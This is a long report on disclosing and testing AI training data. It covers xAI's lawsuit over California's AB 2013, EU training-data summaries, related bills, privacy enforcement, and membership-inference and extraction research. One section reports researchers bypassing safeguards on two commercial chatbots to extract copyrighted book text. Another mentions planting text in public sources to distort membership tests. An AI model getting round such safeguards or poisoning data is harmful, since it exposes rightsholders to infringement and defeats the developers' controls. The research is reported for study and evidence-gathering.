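xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three arguments. The main one is that the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, and that by forcing xAI to publish them the state takes its property without compensation. The company illustrates this with legal data. Many developers might train on material from courts' own websites. One that also found a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, could build a better model, and it would lose that advantage once rivals knew where to look. To show that it treats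 the information as secret, xAI pointed to confidentiality agreements and to limits on which staff can reach the datasets and for how long.

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by compelling it to speak about how it develops its models. Its remaining argument is that the law is unconstitutionally vague, because it never defines "dataset" or how high-level a high-level summary should be.

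On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though this was not enough for an injunction.

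Companies that sue to protect a secret often struggle to persuade a judge that it exists without giving it away. But courts regularly let parties file confidential material under seal, so xAI could have tried to describe a particular source or method to the judge alone.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its view that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom". California replied that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from, and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported the state on the speech claim. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate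 information about commercial products.

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The constitutional claims remain open, the lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers still have to comply with the law. On 30 December 2025, xAI published a limited disclosure that it says reveals no trade secrets. It told the court that California might find the disclosure insufficient.

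### Summaries or lists of works

The trade-secret argument seems strongest for a developer's data proportions and filtering methods, which take expensive experiments to get right and which the European form mostly leaves out. The argument is weaker for the fact that a developer used Common Crawl or Wikipedia, since most of its rivals probably use them too.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an AI policy group that opposes the lawsuit, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for copyrighted works and personal data it obtained from other people. The objection is morally fair but legally incomplete, because a company can have a trade secret in its particular combination of sources even if every source is public. xAI makes this point in its motion, quoting an earlier California case.

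Rightsholders have little use for the mix of training data because they want to know whether a developer used their own works, which a summary by category cannot show. A coalition of European and international rightsholder groups objected in July 2025 that the Commission's form and related guidance did not give them meaningful protection. The Commission had considered requiring more detail, but concluded in its notice that naming specific works would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires. EU legislators would therefore probably have to amend the Act to require lists of works.

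California's bill AB 412 would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Mullin (2025) reports in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* that the bill was delayed until 2026. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the bill as a threat to small developers. When lawmakers took it up again, he argued in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the bill would require information that "often does not exist".

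He has a point about ownership. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something original, so it covers much of the web, and no register lists all those works and their owners. The book list in Bartz took lawyers and experts a great deal of work, even though books are far better catalogued than web pages.

But a developer can record a page's address without knowing who owns the page, so the objection about cost is much weaker against an index of addresses than against a list of owners. The developer could publish a searchable index of the addresses and titles in its final training set and let owners look for their own works. The Allen Institute went further by publishing Olmo 3's data. An index would miss copies that survive under another site's address. A rival could also search it to reconstruct much of the list of sources, so the objection about secrecy applies to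 an index as well as a list of owners.

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make developers disclose training data to individual copyright owners rather than to the public. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The owner would have to declare under oath that they wanted the records only to protect their rights. The developer would then have to provide copies of the works, or records that identify them with certainty. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the works. US copyright owners already use a similar subpoena to identify anonymous infringers online.

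This would suit the novelist better than any summary and would reveal little about the rest of the dataset. But it would still depend on the developer's search of its own records. If the developer replied that it had found nothing, she would have no easy way to check that exclusion claim.

Senator Peter Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in 2024 and again in July 2025, and Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version in January 2026. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would make developers file a notice with the U.S. Copyright Office about the copyrighted works they used. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

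### What privacy regulators have demanded

Privacy regulators can ask for much more than these summaries contain, because they investigate particular companies. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The conditions for lifting the order included a public explanation of how OpenAI used personal data for training and a way for people to object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. The same year the FTC sent OpenAI a long list of questions, including how it had obtained and vetted its training data and which third parties had supplied it.

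An Irish case about Grok shows how such an investigation can develop. On 7 May 2024 the social network X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok. It did not offer an opt-out until 16 July, and at first only some users had it. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, went to the Irish High Court under an urgent procedure it had never used before.

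X agreed within days to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the regulator ended the court case. The commitment was an undertaking to the court, so X could be in contempt for breaking it, and no disclosure law puts comparable pressure on a developer to keep a commitment.

The undertaking did not settle what had happened to the posts X had already fed into its systems. The privacy group noyb, which filed complaints against X in nine European countries, asked about those posts and how X could separate European users' data from everyone else's. X could answer only if it had records tracing posts from user accounts to training runs and then to particular checkpoints. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok.

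The regulator had also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, for an opinion on AI models in general. The Board answered in December 2024 that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A developer that claims nobody could extract personal data from its model needs documents to support the claim. A regulator that cannot confirm the claim from those documents may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to show that it complies with the law.

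Poor records can themselves breach EU privacy law, and the most serious breaches carry fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Under AB 2013, by contrast, a developer with poor records can publish a vague summary and wait for the state to object. EU privacy law helps people whose personal data a developer used, but it does much less for a novelist, because her published book is mostly not personal data about her.

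### Why safety laws do not fill the gap

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make AI companies publish documents, but they aren't laws about training data. xAI's filing makes SB 53 easier to confuse with AB 2013, because it cites the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* as its AB 2013 disclosure, and SB 53 is the law that requires a "frontier AI framework."

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a developer to name its datasets or disclose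 whether it had permission to use them.

A developer's safety framework can still contain a claim about training data, such as that the developer removed detailed material on dangerous viruses before training. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. To test such an exclusion claim, the state's lawyers would need the developer's filter code, logs of what the filter removed, and a complete record of the data that remained.

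## What model and dataset documentation records and omits

An investigator can start with the documents a developer has already published. For a commercial model, these may include a model card or system card, the summaries that EU and California law require, and occasionally a datasheet or a bill of materials. They are free to read, and they commit the developer to an account of its data.

### Cards, datasheets and inventories

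A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, included a section on training data but accepted that developers might be unable to complete it. Many developers publish no card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of models had one. Large companies also sometimes omit or delay documentation. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's delay in publishing its model card for Gemini 2.5 drew the attention of British lawmakers.

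A system card describes a product and its safeguards, and usually focuses on safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated change log, which records that the company revised its account of some safety evaluations six days after publication. Such a log helps an investigator establish what a company was telling the public on a given date.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 as a list of questions for a dataset's makers, including how they collected the data, whether the people in it consented, and whether they kept the raw version after cleaning. A good datasheet can show how the data was acquired and whether its use was permitted, which most model cards don't. But it doesn't describe a training run. The Olmo team trained Olmo 3 on about 1% of the web documents it started with, so a datasheet for the raw collection would reveal little about the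 model's actual training data.

Developers write an AI bill of materials for software to read. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of software components and now cover models and datasets too. A CycloneDX entry for a model can list each training dataset's name, address, sensitivity and owner. SPDX has fields for a dataset's size, how its makers collected and processed it, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. It can also link a model to a dataset with the relationship "trained on". Both formats can record hashes and licences, and both let the author state whether a list is complete.

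A developer who filled in every field would answer many of a court's questions, but a reader could verify only some of the answers. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that checks a model file before running it. The program can recompute the file's hash, but it has to accept the source and licence declared in the manifest. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) mentions a tool that labels each entry in a bill of materials as declared, inferred or unresolved. Those labels would help an expert witness distinguish what the tool worked out from what somebody typed in.

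### Two filings from OpenAI

OpenAI has published training data summaries under both European and Californian law. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the European Commission's form. It is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a web page of five short paragraphs.

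| Question | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | California statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" | All of OpenAI's systems in California, without naming any |
| Which datasets did OpenAI use? | Common Crawl, with no snapshots identified; general descriptions of the rest | No names |
| Which websites did it scrape? | Types of site only | No answer beyond "publicly available data" |
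| How much data? | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video | Trillions of tokens |
| When did it collect the data? | Crawled pages from about March 2013 to May 2026; some other data up to August 2026 | From about 2018 onwards |
| Did it license data? | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", with a description of partnerships | It obtained data through partners |
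| Did it use customers' data? | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings | Yes, with an opt-out |
| Did it use synthetic data? | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Yes |
| Did it train on a particular book or page? | No answer | No answer |

The owner of a news website can learn a little from the EU summary. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so the owner can look for it in the site's server logs. A visit in the logs shows that OpenAI requested a page, but not that it used the page for training. The owner can also search Common Crawl, but won't know which of its many snapshots OpenAI used. The form calls for the domains that OpenAI scraped most, but the company instead lists categories such as patent repositories and document-sharing services.

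OpenAI isn't unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 EU summaries by early August. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. For example, the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, although Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

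The crawling period in OpenAI's EU summary begins in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, yet the only crawler the summary names is one that OpenAI announced in 2023. The earliest pages may have come from someone else's crawl, or the date may refer to when the pages first appeared online. In California, OpenAI puts the start of its data collection at about 2018. The two statements may be compatible, but a lawyer could reasonably ask an OpenAI witness to reconcile them.

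The summary is also vague about pirated material. OpenAI used the US government's list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when filtering out websites. This is weaker than stating that it excluded every listed site, since it doesn't specify which sites OpenAI removed or whether copies of the same books entered the training data from another source.

The model names in the synthetic data section are more informative because they show that GPT-6 Astra learned partly from the output of earlier OpenAI models. An investigator therefore has to ask what those models trained on too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) covers one of them and has the same sentence extending it to later releases. The AI Accountability Lab lists three GPT-5.6 models but could find a summary only for Luna, not for Sol or Terra. The third-party models that also wrote training data for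 GPT-6 Astra can't be traced because OpenAI doesn't name them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start issuing fines. The California page shows its age only as "Updated: 17 days ago". Anyone who may need to rely on such a page should save a dated copy, as Blankvoort and colleagues did with each summary they assessed.

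Anthropic's California filing is more structured than OpenAI's but similarly detailed. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that Anthropic answers the law's twelve items one by one and discloses its use of a general-purpose web crawler, which OpenAI's statement omits. Neither company names a dataset. The law firm expects other developers to model their filings on these two.

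### How well the filings follow the EU form

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the Commission's form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it described a source clearly. An evaluator scores each check as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives more weight to important ones. The scores combine into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). A second evaluator reviews the result.

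A search in January 2026 found only four training data summaries, none from a leading commercial developer, and a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled one. Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Many more providers have filed since then. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness. The best grades mostly belong to smaller European and open projects, such as the French company Pleias and the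 Swiss model Apertus. The lab says the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

These grades measure how well a provider completed the form, and the evaluators had no access to training data to check the answers. A clear and complete but false summary could earn an A. The form is also easier for providers with little to disclose. Bria AI, which reported training its image model only on licensed data, scored 100% on most sections because the form has few questions about licensed data.

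### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers more than the EU form. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their resources, models and products. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could contest the results.

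The average score was about 41 out of 100. Companies averaged 31% on the twelve indicators about how they acquired their data. They averaged 15% on the five about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. This was the lowest average of any topic, and eight companies scored zero on it.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
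| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The overall average fell from 58 the year before, but the drop overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made several others stricter. Companies did still cooperate less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

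Even a perfect score on data acquisition wouldn't settle whether a particular work was in the training data, because most of those indicators cover only a company's five largest sources of each kind. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a company has met its legal duties. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the Index's history, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for four of its newer Granite models.

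### Facts that the forms leave out

Neither disclosure law requires hashes or a list of works. If OpenAI gave a court a dataset and said it was the training data for GPT-6 Astra, the published summary would do little to help verify that, because it would fit almost any dataset that included Common Crawl and had more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

Documentation also often covers more than one model version. OpenAI extends each summary to later releases, and AI Accountability Lab criticises Google for covering whole model families in one document even where their training differed significantly.

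The forms also reveal little about how a developer obtained its copies. Anyone can download books from LibGen, so a developer could call them "publicly available" and let readers assume it had scraped ordinary websites. The forms don't cover datasets that a developer downloaded but never trained on, so a summary of training data would have omitted Anthropic's unused pirated books, which mattered greatly in Bartz.

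Documentation contains little information about later training. Providers filling in the EU form aren't asked which data they used at which stage. For synthetic data, they are asked to name the model that generated the text, but not the source material it worked from. If a developer turned Reddit posts into flashcards, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, it could name the model that generated them without mentioning Reddit in that section.

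Developers publish all these documents without an outside check of the data behind them. Even the internal documentation that the AI Office can request comes from the provider.

### Why an honest developer may not know

Developers clearly choose to leave some of the gaps. OpenAI can presumably look up which Common Crawl snapshots it downloaded, and IBM's scores show that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data. But even a developer that wanted to answer every question would struggle with some.

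A developer may be unable to document all of its training data because it built on another company's model. The Polish project SpeakLeash, for example, made its Bielik model by fine-tuning one from Mistral, and it can't reconstruct what data Mistral used. A developer that buys synthetic data, or generates it with someone else's model, has the same difficulty.

The developer may also have inherited bad records. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins in 2023 and compared the licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. It found that the sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had an error rate of more than 50%. The sites often listed licences that were more permissive than the datasets' creators had intended.

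A larger audit by the group in 2024 covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. Whoever assembles a dataset can put a permissive licence on it without having the right to license its contents. A developer that copies that licence into its records may therefore repeat the mistake in good faith.

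Better record-keeping technology won't correct a wrong licence label. For example, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes cryptographically binding each dataset's source and licence to the finished model, which would preserve a wrong licence along with the rest of the record.

The Index generally gives credit to a company that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the party that holds it. For an investigator, such an answer is more useful than a statement that the data "may include" copyrighted work, because it identifies whom to ask next.

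## Testing a finished model for traces of a work

The novelist does not need the developer's cooperation to test its model. If the weights are public, as Meta's Llama weights are, she can run the model on rented hardware and read the probability it assigns to each token of her book. If she has to use a chatbot or a paid interface, she may see only the text the model writes.

There are two main kinds of test. Membership inference is a statistical test in which the tester measures how well the model predicts a document and infers from this whether the document was in the training data. In extraction, the tester tries to get the model to output the document's text. Membership inference can produce a score for any document, but the score is usually weak evidence. A successful extraction is much stronger evidence, but extraction fails for most documents.

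### How a membership score works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a document, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the document, then averages the results. This average is the loss, and a low loss means the model predicts the document well. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or 0.84. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the simplest test flags any document whose loss falls below a threshold.

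Some documents have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. A model may predict an unseen standard legal notice better than an experimental poem that it trained on. Testers therefore compare the model with a reference model, ideally one that is identical except that it never trained on the document. If the reference model gives the same three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8, its loss is 1.15. The score is the difference between the two models' losses, 0.31. Other scores are meant to work without a reference model. One uses only the least probable tokens in the document, and another adjusts for how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

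All of these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's written output. The tester gives the model the start of a document, collects many continuations and measures how much of their wording matches the rest of the document. In the team's trials on OpenAI's models, the test worked less well on newer ones, such as GPT-4o (2024), than on older ones.

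### Why early tests looked better than they were

To find out whether a test works, researchers need some documents that a model trained on and some that it didn't. Outsiders rarely know which documents a commercial model trained on, so early benchmarks relied on dates. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unused. BookMIA compares famous books with books published after 2023.

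Old and new documents differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. A program could sort many of them correctly by looking for recent names and events, without consulting the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that simple programs of this kind have beaten the best published membership tests on several benchmarks. Differences in topic cause the same problem. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own benchmarks may have the problem with dates. They also built a harder benchmark from older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia summaries.

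When researchers compared documents of the same kind and period, most tests did little better than guessing. Training on a document once might leave almost no trace, or it might leave one that the tests can't detect. To find out which, researchers had to control what a model trained on.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues did this by repeating the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and much smaller model from the makers of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute had released the data for this stage, and the team could reconstruct the training order. The team trained its own copy on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, apart from some substitutions.

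Researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from the website arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and in how well the model predicted them beforehand. The researchers randomly chose one document from each pair to replace a piece of the original training data and held back the other. The Allen Institute's released model served as a comparison, because it had trained on the same data without the inserted documents. The substitutions affected about 0.2% of the positions in the training data.

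The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once. The team had removed any candidate document that shared 40 or more consecutive words with the model's earlier training data. For each document, they then calculated how much better their model predicted it than the twin model did. This gain was larger for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training on a document once leaves a trace.

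The trace was too small to identify most documents. Inserting a document into the training data raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, but the difference between the inserted document and its held-back partner varied by more than that from pair to pair. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the held-back documents, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

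Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. When the team set a separate threshold for each group of documents, the test caught 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. Overall, it caught 16.5% of the inserted documents, and a version of the score that allows for random variation between tokens raised that to 31.4%. Detecting a chapter of a novel is probably more like detecting an arXiv paper than a forum post.

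The evidence was much stronger for groups of documents, because the random variation that hides the effect in one document tends to cancel out over many. With the twin as the reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for a test that would detect training on the inserted documents 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model had trained on none of them.

A real tester would not have the twin, so the team also tried poorer references.

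| Reference | Chance that an inserted document outscores a held-back one | Inserted documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Matched pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 76.7% | 3.8% | 13 |
| A model trained on the twin's data in a different order | 74.5% | 3.7% | 14 |
| The public checkpoint from before midtraining | 60.3% | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (loss alone) | 51.9% | 1.4% | Not reported |

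A reference model trained in a different order was almost as good as the twin, but training one requires the developer's data and training recipe. Someone testing a commercial model will rarely have even an earlier checkpoint, and may well need more than 87 pairs.

### Repetition, fading and later training

Repetition made documents much easier to detect. Among full arXiv papers, the test caught 6% of those that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, again at a 1% false-positive rate. The figures for repeated papers are approximate, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. The results suggest that the test is far more likely to detect a popular article that many websites have copied than an obscure one, at least if the developer didn't remove the duplicates.

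The trace also faded as training continued. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end of the stage. An outsider usually sees only the final model, but someone checking a developer's training record can look for the stronger effect in checkpoints saved during training.

After both models went through the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained. A developer therefore can't assume that turning a base model into a chatbot will erase signs of what it trained on.

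The format of the text also matters. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX, the code scientists use for typesetting, and then scored text taken from the PDF versions. The effect was only about a third as large, though this was a small exploratory test. A publisher that uses its print files to test a model trained on web pages may lose much of the signal in the same way.

### What a positive score is worth

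A court that admits a membership test must still decide how far the result should change its view. The likelihood ratio helps with this by dividing the share of documents used in training that the test flags by the share of unused documents that it flags. For the single-document test in the OLMo 2 experiment, the ratio is 3.8% ÷ 1%, or 3.8.

Suppose other evidence suggests a 10% chance that the developer used a document. Out of 10,000 such documents, the developer would have used 1,000. The test would flag 38 of these and 90 of the 9,000 unused ones. Only about 30% of the 128 flagged documents would have been in the training data. If other evidence, such as a download log, had already put the chance at 50%, a positive result would raise it to about 79%.

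A negative result gives the court almost no evidence about whether the developer used a document. It would lower a 50% chance that the developer used it to 49.3%, and a 10% chance to 9.7%, because the test misses nearly all the documents that the developer used.

False positives are most misleading when someone tests a large catalogue and reports only the positive results. At a 1% false positive rate, a publisher that tested 10,000 books the model was not trained on could expect about 100 positive results. An expert witness should therefore disclose how many works they tested, including those that tested negative.

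A test on 13 matched pairs is more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 5%, or 16, so a positive result would raise a 10% chance that the model was trained on the work to 64%, and a 50% chance to 94%. These figures apply only if the comparison documents really are comparable and the reference model is as close to the tested model as the twin is.

### Near-copies and rewritten text

A document may get a positive score because the model trained on a similar one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, examined this by fine-tuning copies of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on news articles. They chose 200 articles that had close but not identical versions elsewhere, such as syndicated copies. Each model trained on a different random selection of the articles, so the team could see what happened when an article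 was absent but its near-duplicates were present.

The test was set to flag 1% of unused articles, but it flagged 99.7% of those whose near-copies were in the model's training data. Unused articles without near-copies were flagged at close to the intended rate, so the near-copies caused the false alarms. Removing the closest matches and retraining the model did not solve the problem. With the test set to allow 5% false alarms, it still wrongly flagged more than 90% of unused articles when less similar versions remained in the training data. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the article had much less effect, producing 10% false alarms at the same setting.

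The importance of ruling out near-copies depends on the claim. A syndicated copy may serve just as well as the original if a newspaper wants to prove that a developer trained on its reporting, but the test doesn't help if the newspaper has to prove that the developer took the article from its subscriber-only site. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers who can't rule out near-copies report only that the model trained on some version of the text. They would rely on signed manifests, access logs or an inspection of the training set to prove that the training data included a specific record.

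A developer could also weaken the tests by rewriting documents before training on them. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned models on paraphrased text and found that membership scores fell, although the models still learned from the content. Some signal remained, but the researchers concluded that membership inference alone is insufficient evidence in a copyright dispute. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) show that outsiders can also push a test towards a false positive or a false negative by planting text in public sources.

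### Recovering books from open models

Extraction avoids many of these difficulties because the evidence is the text itself. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirate collection that Anthropic had also downloaded. Meta's Llama models were among those trained on it.

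The team gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which took about 27,000 steps for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% probability would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time.

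They checked the threshold on books published after the Llama 3.1 models' training data ended. In one 2025 novel, every passage had a probability below a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. When they tried a Ta-Nehisi Coates book from Books3, they could extract only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

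The results varied widely between books. From the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, which has 70 billion weights, the researchers could extract overlapping passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Most of the 200 books yielded less than 2%. Across random passages from Books3, the rate for this model was about 0.6%. A low average memorization rate quoted by a developer is therefore weak evidence about any particular book.

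The researchers then generated all of *Harry Potter* from the Llama model. They supplied only the first few words, fed the model's own output back to it, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever it stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions over memorization difficult, since a model may have memorized one of an author's books but not another. The plaintiffs in Bartz avoided this problem because their class claim was about downloading.

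### Recovering books from commercial models

Commercial models are harder to test because they are built to converse rather than to continue a text, and many have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered long passages of books from four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more. For two of the models, they first had to get around the safeguards.

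They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Did the team bypass safeguards? | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
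| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by how much they had memorized. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. Although the team chose books that Llama had memorized well, most of its attempts on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. As a control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not extract it from any of them.

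Ahmed and colleagues did not count output that merely resembled a book. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and similar events, but none of its text met the standard for extraction. A model can learn names and plots from reviews, summaries and fan sites, so a good summary of the novelist's book would not prove the model was trained on it.

Hosted models also change or disappear. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. Anyone who may need this evidence should test the model while it is available and save the exact version, settings, prompts and outputs, including the failed attempts.

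### Why long verbatim output is better evidence

A membership score can be interpreted only against a threshold, a reference model and a set of comparison documents, and the other side can dispute all three. By contrast, a judge can compare extracted text directly with the book. Long passages of distinctive prose are also extremely unlikely to match by chance, as the tests on unused books show. The Munich court reasoned similarly about the song lyrics.

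A tester still has to rule out other explanations for a match. The model could have received the passage in the prompt or found it through a web search, so the tester should keep the prompt short and switch off search. The passage should not be a famous quotation or standard wording. The tester should also try the same procedure on comparable works that the model can't have trained on, to see how often the procedure produces false matches.

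A successful extraction proves only that the recovered passages were in the training data. If a tester recovers three pages of a novel, the model may have learned them from a published excerpt. If she recovers most of the chapters, it is much harder to argue that the training data didn't contain the whole book.

### Planting a marker in advance

An owner can make later testing easier by adding something unique to a work before publishing it. Banaei and colleagues mention three such additions: canaries, which are usually random strings; copyright traps, which are made-up passages hidden in a text; and watermarks, which are subtle patterns in the text or its characters.

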